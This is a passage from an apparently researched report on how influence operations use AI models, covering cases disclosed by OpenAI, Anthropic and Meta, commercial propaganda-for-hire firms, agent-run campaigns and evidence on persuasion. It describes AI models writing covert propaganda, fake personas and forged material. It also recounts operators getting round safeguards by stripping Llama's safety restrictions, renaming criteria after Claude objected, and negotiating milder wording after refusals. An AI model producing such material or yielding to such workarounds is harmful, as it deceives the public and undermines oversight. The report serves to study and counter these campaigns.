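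In a second test, Wack and colleagues compared June with October and found more attention to guns, crime and international news in October. The Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October could have caused some of the increase, but the increases for guns and crime remained after they accounted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They acknowledge that using AI may have changed the mix of topics without the operators intending it.

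The researchers tested persuasiveness in a survey experiment with 880 American adults, using ten randomly chosen articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Participants read an article and rated how far they agreed with its main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods increased agreement compared with a baseline. The older ones did so slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in credibility. The AI versions therefore did about as well as articles that professional partisan outlets had written for real audiences.

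DCWeekly thus published more articles, in original wording, without a measurable loss of persuasiveness. The study can't show whether the site saved money, because its costs are unknown. The study also tested politically slanted news articles, which are easier to produce than comments that have to convince a forum's regulars that a fellow member wrote them.

Later evidence suggests that AI can reduce costs other than writing. Wack and colleagues note that after DCWeekly was exposed, the campaign quickly set up several similar sites. The security company Recorded Future (2024) describes John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, as DCWeekly's reported owner. It now attributes part of a network it calls CopyCop to him. Dougan has denied that a set of later sites belonged to a Russian influence operation. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* reports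 at least 200 new CopyCop websites since January 2025. If a model can fill a replacement site with news in a day, losing a site costs the operator much less.

CopyCop also seems to have moved to the kind of model that Musser expected propagandists to fall back on. Recorded Future (2025) found that the network was probably using two versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3, with the safety restrictions removed, to generate articles. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped to pay for the equipment. The operators may have chosen this setup more for secrecy than for savings, but it also meant that no AI company could close their account.

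### What real budgets would show

The worked example's least supported assumption is that writing takes 30% of the budget, and the estimated saving depends heavily on it. With fast review and 80% usable drafts, a campaign that spent 10% of its budget on writing would save about 9% overall, while one that spent 60% would save about 52%.

Published totals don't establish what share of a campaign's spending goes to writing. Musser cites an estimate that governments paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020, but not how the firms spent it. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a team of 400 people at the Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height during the 2016 election. That is about two and a half pieces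 per person per week, whereas Cyber Front Z wanted 200 comments in a shift. Either the count leaves out most of what the team wrote, or the team spent most of its time on other work, in which case free text would have saved the agency very little.

The most useful evidence would be one contractor's payroll and invoices from before and after it adopted a language model, perhaps from a leak or a court case. These would need to show separately the hours spent on writing, reviewing and account maintenance, and the amounts paid for new accounts, advertising and influencers. Records of how many drafts the reviewers rejected would replace Musser's borrowed figures, ideally with separate counts for general posts and posts meant for one community.

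Such records could also help show whether Schroeder and colleagues or their critics are right. If the contractor needed fewer writers but just as many people to run the accounts, AI would have removed only a small obstacle. If it needed fewer of both and the campaign still reached as many people outside its own network, agents would be taking over work whose demand for staff was supposed to keep such campaigns small.

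## Campaigns run or backed by governments

In July 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts that were part of a Russian bot farm. The bot farm's software, Meliorator, used AI to invent people in bulk, many of them supposedly American, whose accounts posted pro-Russian messages. One account posed as an American voter and replied to a candidate's post about Ukraine with a video of Vladimir Putin defending the war. According to the department, a deputy editor-in-chief at RT led the development of the software, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, later ran the operation through a private organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money.

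X suspended the accounts. Officials did not rate the operation on the Breakout Scale, but investigators had found Meliorator in use only on X, which suggests Category One or Two. They described invented identities but no attempt to learn how any particular American community writes.

Most of what outsiders know about later campaigns comes from the companies whose models the operators used. These companies can read the prompts, so they often know exactly what an operator asked for. They usually know less about who paid for the campaign, and even less about what happened to the text after the model generated it.

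### Posing as ordinary Americans

A Chinese campaign against American data centres resembles the Mill Street case on a national scale. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls it "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators asked ChatGPT in Chinese for short comments and images in which Americans of varied backgrounds complained that data centres were raising their electricity bills. OpenAI thinks the operators were probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments.

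Some of the material drew on accurate reporting. The operators asked for comic strips based on a regional newspaper's articles about the auctions in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the strips next to links to real news stories.

The same team also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. In those roles, it wanted to encourage a former Chinese police officer living in America to talk about the country's "dark side". It also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks.

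A role such as "mother" or "clerk" gives a model a point of view, but not the habits of any group that person belongs to. OpenAI doesn't say that the operators collected a community's posts for the model to copy. It didn't assign the campaign a Breakout category, and it found no evidence that the material had spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own accounts.

OpenAI rated a second Chinese cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", as Category One. One of its users called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. The users requested short, colloquial comments in bulk, along with cartoons about American trade policy that were to show President Trump but never Xi Jinping. Their vocabulary suggested a link to China's police, though OpenAI couldn't establish which institution they worked for.

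OpenAI has a stake in both cases because it depends on data centres and because accounts connected to the second cluster falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. It acknowledges, however, that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had.

### Borrowed authority

Operators who can't build a convincing crowd may be more successful at making an institution look credible. The Russia-linked campaign whose operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign of their first language was promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that the company traced some AI-written social media posts to the institute's website.

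ChatGPT had written posts that promoted the institute's articles, replies to users of the newsletter platform Substack, and German-language posts for a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the German government. It had not written the articles themselves. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site attributed to experts and found that 34 had been copied from work published elsewhere. An article on migration appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

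The site listed among its experts at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never heard of the institute, according to Brandt. Fortune (2026) found that other listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute rejects the charge that it isn't a legitimate think tank. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences, but OpenAI couldn't work out how they were connected to the operators. OpenAI thinks the accounts very likely came from Russia, but it doesn't name a Russian government body behind the campaign.

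The instruction to hide Russian traces covered only what ChatGPT wrote, and the old kind of language error still appeared in the part of the operation that didn't use the chatbot. One article on the site referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans called that government the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. Someone had apparently written the article in one of those languages and run it through a translation program.

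The social media posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels had about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the whole campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more operations, a Russian one with a false think tank and an Iranian one with false journalists. The Russian operation, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", is the most widely spread that the company has disrupted. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Category Five, a level none of the company's earlier cases had reached.

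Very little of that reach came from AI-written propaganda. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports about their own work to an unknown superior. Those reports described a Social Research Center in Latin America, which the operators seem to have controlled through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Publicly, the center studied the Indian diaspora in the region. It recruited local people who, as far as OpenAI can tell, did their research in good faith and didn't know they were working for Russians. Much of what the center published appeared to be these employees' original research (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators also asked ChatGPT for some fakes, including supposedly leaked documents, but these were a minority of their requests.

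The rating comes from a trick played on schools in Peru. The operators claimed that they had impersonated a regional education authority and persuaded some schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera as a fighter for independence, but Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says that a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera.

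A politician's response meets the definition of Category Five, but nobody had to mistake a machine for a member of their community. The schools had to believe that an instruction came from the education authority. The story then spread to Europe through an existing quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. OpenAI also found that the operators had taken credit for other events they didn't cause, so the operators' own reports are weak evidence without outside confirmation.

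The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used AI more in its public-facing work. The operators invented seven authors, used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles in their names, and published almost 100 of them in small outlets around the world. Most of the articles were about the war between the United States and Iran. At least 21 appeared in Middle East Monitor, a British outlet that has since removed the authors' pages. Others appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can post without staff review.

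Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write text that felt authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years ago. But the text only had to read like the work of a competent freelance writer, a style that many different communities accept. It is also unclear whether a government was involved. OpenAI thought the activity looked like a company's work for a paying client, but couldn't identify either one.

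Across the two operations, OpenAI found that efforts to place stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those using fake social media accounts. This fits Simon and Altay's argument that a lack of audience and trust limits operators more than a lack of text.

### A radio station in Bangui

The government-linked case closest to community-style alignment is in the Central African Republic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, who used the company's model, Claude, to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local FM station. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project, had found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, Wagner's influence branch, and believes Russia's foreign intelligence service took control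 of Politology in late 2023.

The operator chose the topics and supplied the talking points, which mostly praised the country's government and Wagner and attacked France and the local opposition. Claude turned them into scripts, posts, graphics and briefings, most of which read as if a Central African journalist had written them. The operator told Claude to avoid the formatting habits that give away machine-written text.

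The operation also regularly exported posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels to analyse their style, clone it and distribute the results. Anthropic mentions this only in a picture caption and doesn't say whether the posts served as in-context examples or how good the copies were. It doesn't mention any fine-tuning. The channels were already connected to the operation. A perfect copy would have sounded like an existing pro-Russian channel, which would help keep a channel's tone consistent but is different from passing for a member of a community that doesn't yet trust the operation.

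Claude also did much of the office work, which reduced the cost of management as well as writing. It drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, wrote job descriptions, and devised a scoring system for the staff's articles. The operator then used the scores to get Claude's recommendations on whom to keep or fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring had a political slant, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on.

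Other requests went beyond propaganda. The operator kept files on opposition politicians and forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry. The operator also wanted Claude to name real people as militants to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

Anthropic rated the operation Category Four, the highest rating among the nine influence cases it described. The radio station broadcast the material every day, Telegram channels amplified it, and local news outlets carried it. The operator also got airtime for the material on the national broadcaster by offering places in a training programme that Russian state media run for foreign journalists. The station was part of the operation, so its own broadcasts wouldn't count as a breakout in Nimmo's sense, and the case for Category Four depends on the other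 outlets.

Russian state media also had the advantage of an existing audience. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users worked as editors or writers for outlets including RT and Sputnik. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, and spread false claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's election in September 2025. Several outlets then repeated the same story, so that it seemed independently confirmed. An employee of a Russian state outlet used Claude to write captions and voiceover scripts, at least one of which went on air. In each case, Claude did sub-editing work for an existing newsroom. Anthropic did not assign these accounts a Breakout category. The published items it could match to them ranged from broadcast copy to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views.

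### Officials who wanted other people to speak

Three Iranian state propaganda institutions used Claude mainly for planning. Their staff produced manuals, lists of targets and systems of personas, and turned government bulletins into posts in six languages. An official of one institution said the role of its cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director". The posts were meant to look as if foreign writers had written them, and the hashtag campaigns as if ordinary citizens had started them. During the 2026 war, one of the operations attributed false claims to Western research institutes, including RAND and Brookings.

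Anthropic found the Iranian accounts through its own investigations. The users had hidden their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, but they kept naming their cities, employers and jobs in their prompts. Anthropic rated their operations Category Three because channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards had spread the content on several platforms.

Anthropic links one campaign with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its operators used Claude to attack the Muslim Brotherhood and to discredit UN experts who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. They had about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. To make the government's arguments seem to come from local witnesses, they also used the name of a real Sudanese human rights group and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human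 Rights Council without mentioning the Emirates.

Anthropic's findings include testimony delivered in a live session of the council, but Anthropic says in the case study that it can't confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience. It rated the campaign Category Three because a higher category would have required evidence of wide public attention or an effect on policy.

### How much of this was imitation

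Few of these operators needed a model that could write like a community. The Russian state-media desks needed translation and editing, the Chinese teams wanted many short comments, and the operators of Dark Clark wanted help with their paperwork. An unmodified chatbot can do all of this. Asking for text "without Russian traces" or "without the marks of AI" removes clues about the writer but doesn't make the text sound like any particular community.

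The clearest imitation of a voice in Anthropic's cases came from people linked not to a government but to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition movement in exile. They had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style, and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an account run with AI. This shows that operators already use a person's past posts the way researchers do. But they imitated only one person, and the contacts had a reason to trust the account before reading its messages. Anthropic doesn't report how many contacts became suspicious.

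A Chinese operation used Claude to write messages that came close to sounding like an insider's. The operation sought to recruit informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur fighters, rather than to spread propaganda. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies. The operator then told Claude to play an Arabic-speaking expert and check the messages for dialect and military vocabulary. A foreign operator might otherwise have had to hire an insider for this review. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator may have been a contractor for China's state security services, but doesn't report whether anyone in Syria agreed to help.

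The operations that imitated an insider's voice most closely did not get the highest ratings for spread, as we would expect if that voice were what got material to new audiences.

| Operation | Voice the model was asked for | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs (China) | Casual commenters | One |
| MEK-linked network (not a government) | One activist, copied from past posts | Two |
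| Burke Institute (Russia) | Writers with no trace of Russian | Low Three |
| Iranian state institutions | Foreign writers and ordinary citizens | Three |
| Emirati campaign | Influencers and independent witnesses | Three |
| Central African Republic (Russia) | Local journalists and friendly Telegram channels | Four |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Mostly none, since it wrote internal reports | Five |

The ratings suggest that operators who want a large audience have found easier ways than imitation to reach one, such as a radio station or a forged instruction. But seven operations are too few to show that imitation is useless, and the scale underrates operations that work through personal relationships, as the MEK-linked one did.

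### More content, often careless

At least up to late 2025, most documented campaigns used AI to produce content in bulk. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that AI increased speed and scale but that the quality was low. They based this on well-documented campaigns, several of them linked to the Russian or Chinese governments. One was a network they called "Falsos Amigos", very likely located in China. Its 11 websites and 16 social media accounts republished articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN in several languages and hid where the articles came from. The AI-written summaries were flowery and full of emojis, and some of the pictures still had CGTN's logo.

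Spamouflage, the pro-Chinese network that Nimmo had placed in Category Two, tried to create believable American personas who talked about US politics. In its videos, the presenters' lips were out of sync with their words, and the scripts contained grammatical errors. Another pro-Chinese network, Shadow Play, had at least 30 YouTube channels with AI voiceovers and received 120 million views, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found little sign of genuine engagement.

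A campaign that gets little engagement may still reach many people. Few people reacted to posts by CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites, but the French government's agency for detecting foreign interference online judged that the operation had achieved very high visibility. People can see a story, or hear others discuss it, without liking or sharing the original post.

The finding about quality may also be becoming outdated. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy published it eleven months before OpenAI exposed Bogus Bylines, whose articles were good enough for outside editors to accept.

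### Why the known cases may mislead

A company can examine only what people do with its own models. OpenAI found that ChatGPT had written the Burke Institute's promotional posts, but for most of the website it could only rule out its own models. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations favours Chinese open-weight models running locally, which the company can't monitor. It couldn't explain why the two clusters it caught had used ChatGPT.

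This gap matters especially for community-style alignment, because researchers usually fine-tune open-weight models to imitate a community. An operator who did the same on private hardware wouldn't appear in either company's records, so the small number of reported cases is weak evidence that such campaigns are rare.

Even on a company's own service, much of the relevant activity looks innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts requests such as translating a text or building a website in a "gray zone", because their purpose depends on context that the prompt may not contain. An operator who asks for a friendly comment about a bus route would be hard to tell from a resident who asks for the same thing. The operators in the published cases often made themselves easier to identify by uploading strategy documents, naming their employers or asking for reports to their superiors,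 so the published cases probably leave out more careful operators.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they aren't typical. Readers can't use them to estimate how common government campaigns are, or what share of those campaigns use AI. Choosing novel cases may make misuse look more inventive than it usually is, while the absence of operators careful enough to avoid detection would make it look clumsier.

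Low Breakout ratings need similar caution. Anthropic sometimes closes an account while the operator is still preparing, so an operation may have reached nobody because the company interrupted it. The company also cannot track material once it is published and relies on other investigators to learn where it went. In the Central African case, All Eyes on Wagner and its partner organisation tipped off Anthropic, even though the operator had been using Claude to produce material every day.

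## Campaigns sold as a service

The firm that owns the car park on Mill Street could hire an agency that already has accounts, software to run them and a model to write the posts, instead of giving an employee forty accounts to run. The same agency could then run forty accounts that support the closure for a bicycle shop. Residents would see an argument between two invented groups, and neither customer would need to know about the other.

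Such an agency can spread its costs. If it spends *F* on software and personas and a further *v* on running each campaign, then with *k* clients the cost per campaign is

*F*/*k* + *v*

Suppose *F* is $60,000 and *v* is $5,000. A single client would have to pay $65,000, but ten clients would pay only $11,000 each. Cheap text lowers *v*, while adding clients spreads the costs that cheap text doesn't reduce, which Musser thinks are often larger. Software is easier to share between clients than personas are, because a persona that has spent months opposing the closure can't suddenly support it for the next client.

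Anthropic points out that hiring a firm also lets customers deny involvement, and lets people who couldn't build an influence operation buy one. Governments use contractors too. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the same contractor did work for Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, and for a network run by an organisation that Moscow's city government founded.

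Some sellers also do ordinary marketing. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to praise Russia's role in Africa and to write advertisements for companies in Russia, including unlicensed gambling sites. In Kenya, one person had Claude write tweets in batches of 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous public comment. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same person reused the template word for word to promote retail brands, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic rated the Kenyan operation Category One because it stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on a single platform.

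### Several clients, several politics

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an early case of such a business using a model for more than writing. The operator ran more than 100 personas on Facebook and X, each with its own political leaning, for clients in several countries. Claude wrote the personas' replies in the appropriate languages. It also decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts, based on what the client wanted.

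The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but that figure doesn't show how many people replied or changed their minds. None of the content went viral, but the operator doesn't seem to have wanted it to. The operator had the personas promote moderate political views over a long period. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but couldn't confirm a link to any government.

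A larger operation relied on fake news sites. Anthropic traced about 70 of them to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the material. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists.

Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and adapted others from real news. Sometimes it turned one report into two articles with opposite political slants for different audiences, or added a political angle to a story that had none. The main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. One day in September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region.

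Anthropic concludes that the agency changed its politics to suit whoever was paying. That is plausible, but Anthropic couldn't confirm who had commissioned any of the articles. The strongest hint of a client is the 318 articles about Congo, which usually supported the country's government but make up less than 4% of the total. The network also designed its articles to rank the sites higher in search results, as a business seeking visitors for advertising would, so opposite slants don't prove it had opposing customers. Most of the articles got little visible response, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

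A network based in Israel had a larger following, and Meta thinks it worked for several distinct clients. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The operators created pages that posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists, then used automated accounts to post AI-written comments that made the pages look busy. The network spread anti-government messages in Iran and Angola, partisan content in Togo and Gabon, and anti-Muslim content in France, Britain and Australia. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of its Instagram accounts, though Meta doesn't say how many of those belonged to real people.

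Most of this work required little knowledge of any community. A comment on the network's own page had to suit the post above it, but the page had no regulars to judge whether the writer belonged. Some of the accounts aimed at New York's mayoral campaign also posted in local Facebook groups, where members might have noticed an outsider. Meta doesn't report how those members reacted.

Another commercial project came closer to selling posts that sound as if insiders wrote them. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The user had Claude sort social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf into six groups, such as clerical, military and rural. Claude also wrote posts in four languages for personas meant to pass as supporters or opponents of the Iranian government. Anthropic suspects that the vendor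 was building a stock of fake accounts for later use. It caught the project at the pilot stage and doesn't think anyone had used the accounts.

### What the sellers promise

A customer who buys influence can't easily check whether it worked, so the seller has a reason to exaggerate. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, marketed a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". Anthropic found that the company had used Claude to build a real system. The system combined census data with millions of voter records to identify sensitive issues of race, religion and royalty in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. It also controlled about 1,000 fake X accounts and a false news site called Malaysia Pulse.

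Detailed targeting didn't give the operation much reach. Anthropic rated it Category Two, with no evidence that it had reached real communities. The operation's dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, but Anthropic couldn't verify the figures. The dashboard also let users choose how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request in support of Malaysia's prime minister was for a million. Artificial views may impress a customer or make a politician look popular, but they don't measure how many Malaysians saw a post.

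The company also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. It presented its platform as a tool against disinformation while its operators fabricated dossiers about an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude refused some requests, including after recognising one dossier as political defamation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and continued their work.

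GoLaxy, a Beijing-based company, made more ambitious claims. It publicly offers to collect data and analyse public sentiment for Chinese businesses and the government. In September 2025, the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released nearly 400 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents. The New York Times reported that the company claims in these documents that it can reshape public opinion on the government's behalf with a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro.

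The system first gathers information about its targets. In a podcast, Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Laws*, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, the Vanderbilt researchers who revealed the documents, described how it collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates resilient personas. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *Wicked Problems Lab* says the profiles covered lawmakers and activists. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* adds that, according to Goldstein, GoLaxy used models such as DeepSeek to help create fake profiles and map social networks. The system tailors messages to individuals rather than to a community's way of writing.

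The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy and that the firm employed nearly 1,000 people. Its links to Chinese intelligence and the military are less certain. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) says only that GoLaxy "claims to have worked for" them.

The evidence for its results is weaker still. Thomson, writing for The Register, quotes a translated passage in which the company claims to have "already produced certain political effects in relevant state departments", which could mean almost anything. The Vanderbilt researchers also describe operations aimed at Hong Kong's protests in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024. But the Hong Kong operation predated ChatGPT and DeepSeek, so it isn't evidence of what the system achieves with a modern language model. The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy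 was trying to build and sell, but they don't establish that its personas fooled people.

An operator's claims can mislead investigators as well as customers. OpenAI first put Stop News in Category Three, largely because the operation appeared to have formed partnerships with British websites. Later research found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had added material to the websites without the site administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category Two.

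### Presenters who may have no client

Some networks that look like propaganda may simply be making money from viewers. In *Pundit by Prompt*, a Graphika investigation, Sadek and Turner (2026) found more than 300 accounts, channels and other assets on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller sites that posted or promoted commentary on world affairs. About half used a recurring set of AI-generated presenters. More than 140 YouTube channels instead carried deepfakes of real people, including the American television host Rachel Maddow.

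Much of the commentary was factual and unbiased, but criticism of the West and praise for China recurred, which might suggest a political sponsor. But the presenters also discussed gold, silver and investment, and one of them appeared on 154 channels. Both would make sense for a business trying to get as many views as possible. Sadek and Turner couldn't identify the operators or confirm that the channels belonged to one network. They think the channels probably shared tools for making and promoting videos.

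The same face appeared on 154 channels, which made them unconvincing as a crowd. Viewers noticed and turned the presenter into a meme. The videos still attracted views and subscribers, some of whom left comments and questions, even though most of the YouTube videos carried a label saying that AI had generated, altered or dubbed them. More than 200 of the YouTube channels had disappeared by the time Graphika published its findings in July 2026.

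If profit was the only motive, many of these channels would not count as influence operations, because their owners wouldn't have been trying to shape opinion, even though their viewers would have heard the same political commentary.

### What agents do and what people decide

The strongest public claim about automation comes from *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times story based largely on unnamed US officials and security researchers. These sources said that groups in Iran, China and Israel had built AI agents from open-weight Chinese models. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, posted from them and coordinated their messages. The officials called this one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

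The sources described the Chinese and Iranian campaigns as state-backed and traced two Israeli ones to private companies. ChinaTechNews' reprint of the story, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), identifies one as IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its agents reportedly created thousands of accounts that joined discussions of Israel's national election. Some of their posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. IntelEye may have had two customers, or one who wanted to make the argument more heated.

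Public evidence doesn't fully support the claim about Iran. Frenkel and colleagues describe accounts that posed as Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and had nearly 80,000 followers. Meta describes what seems to be the same network, with about 79,400 followers on Instagram, but it removed only 35 accounts, which a small team could run by hand. Meta says that AI produced some of the content, and Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) gives memes as an example. Neither mentions agents opening or running the accounts. The officials may have had intelligence that Meta didn't publish, or known of accounts on other platforms.

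Meta's evidence of automation is elsewhere in its report, in its example of the Israeli commercial network and its mass-produced comments. Meta says such systems need "minimal human intervention per unit of output". A campaign that depended on one person's week of planning would still fit that description if it produced 100,000 comments, because each comment would have taken almost no human effort.

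Even the officials called the agents' work crude, and other evidence suggests that few operators had adopted agents. Two Six Technologies, a US national security contractor, studied inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. Each country had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts throughout, and their output fell by half. The operators mostly reused old accounts and were not widely using agents to create new ones. The study covers only one platform and counts only the accounts its researchers recognised.

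Tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, also showed limits. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that the model needed substantial human direction for most steps and couldn't effectively manage a network of personas or coordinate their posts by itself. The fully trained version refused the task from the start, which helps explain why operators would turn to open-weight models and, in most cases, switch off their safeguards. These results are consistent with the officials' account, because an agent can attempt every stage of a campaign and do several of them badly.

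Two operations that weren't clearly commercial show in more detail how people and software divide the work. In Bangladesh, one person set up a program that had Claude write at least 300 false stories for rural supporters of the Awami League, a party out of power. The stories became videos, and another program scheduled their upload. The MEK-linked network that copied an activist's writing style also had a shared agent, which kept its instructions in permanent files.

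| Operation | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Persona service of 2025 | Chose each persona's reaction to a post and wrote its replies | Gave each persona its politics |
| Kenyan marketer | Turned talking points into batches of 50 tweets | Chose the topics, arguments and hashtags |
| Bangladeshi news operation | Wrote stories in fixed batches and scheduled videos | Built the system and chose the party to support |
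| MEK-linked network | Produced content without a person directing each session | Corrected the content and approved it through a committee |
| Agent-run networks described by US officials | Opened accounts, posted and coordinated messages | Set up the agents and usually removed the models' safeguards |

In each case with available details, people chose the political side and the software took over repeated decisions. The persona service came closest to the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues fear, because Claude responded to other users post by post. But Anthropic doesn't report that the system learned from the results or changed its strategy without being told to.

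Operators also choose how much of their text to check. The MEK-linked network employed correctors and managers, perhaps because a political movement has to keep its message consistent. An agency with 70 disposable news sites has less to lose from a bad article, and by skipping review it avoids most of the cost Musser expected for machine-written text. Stop News seems to have saved money this way. One of its French video captions used "ces" ("these") where it needed "ses" ("his" or "its"), an error that wasn't in ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI concluded that someone had probably transcribed the caption from the audio, and that nobody who knew French had proofread it.

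## Whether sounding like an insider changes minds

Companies that expose influence campaigns can often count followers and views, but they rarely learn whether anyone changed their mind. To judge what an insider's voice adds, it helps to separate three things a fake post can do. Suppose one of the forty accounts on the town forum posts that closing Mill Street will slow the bus. First, residents have to see the post. Those who do may believe it, either because the argument is good or because they take the writer for a neighbour. Even residents who find it unconvincing may conclude, after reading the other thirty-nine accounts, that most of the town opposes the closure.

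A good imitation might keep a moderator from deleting the post, make the writer seem trustworthy, or make forty accounts look like forty residents. Schroeder and colleagues emphasize apparent agreement most, because they expect people to follow their peers more than the evidence. Most research on AI persuasion instead measures how a good argument affects someone who is already paying attention to it.

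### Who saw the Russian tweets of 2016

The Internet Research Agency's human-written American personas were an early attempt to pose as insiders. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the 2016 election campaign and matched their answers to the tweets in their feeds.

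In this sample, 1% of users saw 70% of the Russian material, and 10% saw 98% of it. In the last month before the election, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favored Donald Trump.

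By election day, 75–80% of the exposure came from retweets by ordinary accounts that the users followed. Some real users evidently thought the tweets were worth sharing, which suggests that clumsy writing wasn't the campaign's main limitation.

Eady and colleagues then compared each person's views before the campaign with their views just before the election. They detected no link between exposure and changes in opinion on eight policy issues, perceived polarisation or voting. For all but one of 18 measures of opinion and polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but they could have missed smaller ones. (A standard deviation measures how far people's answers typically lie from the average.)

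The study also can't establish cause and effect, because nobody assigned the tweets at random. A tweet counted as exposure if it appeared in a user's feed, whether or not the user read it. The people with the heaviest exposure also had little room to move further towards Trump. The results are better evidence of who saw the posts than of how the same posts would affect an undecided reader on a small forum.

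### Secret accounts on r/changemyview

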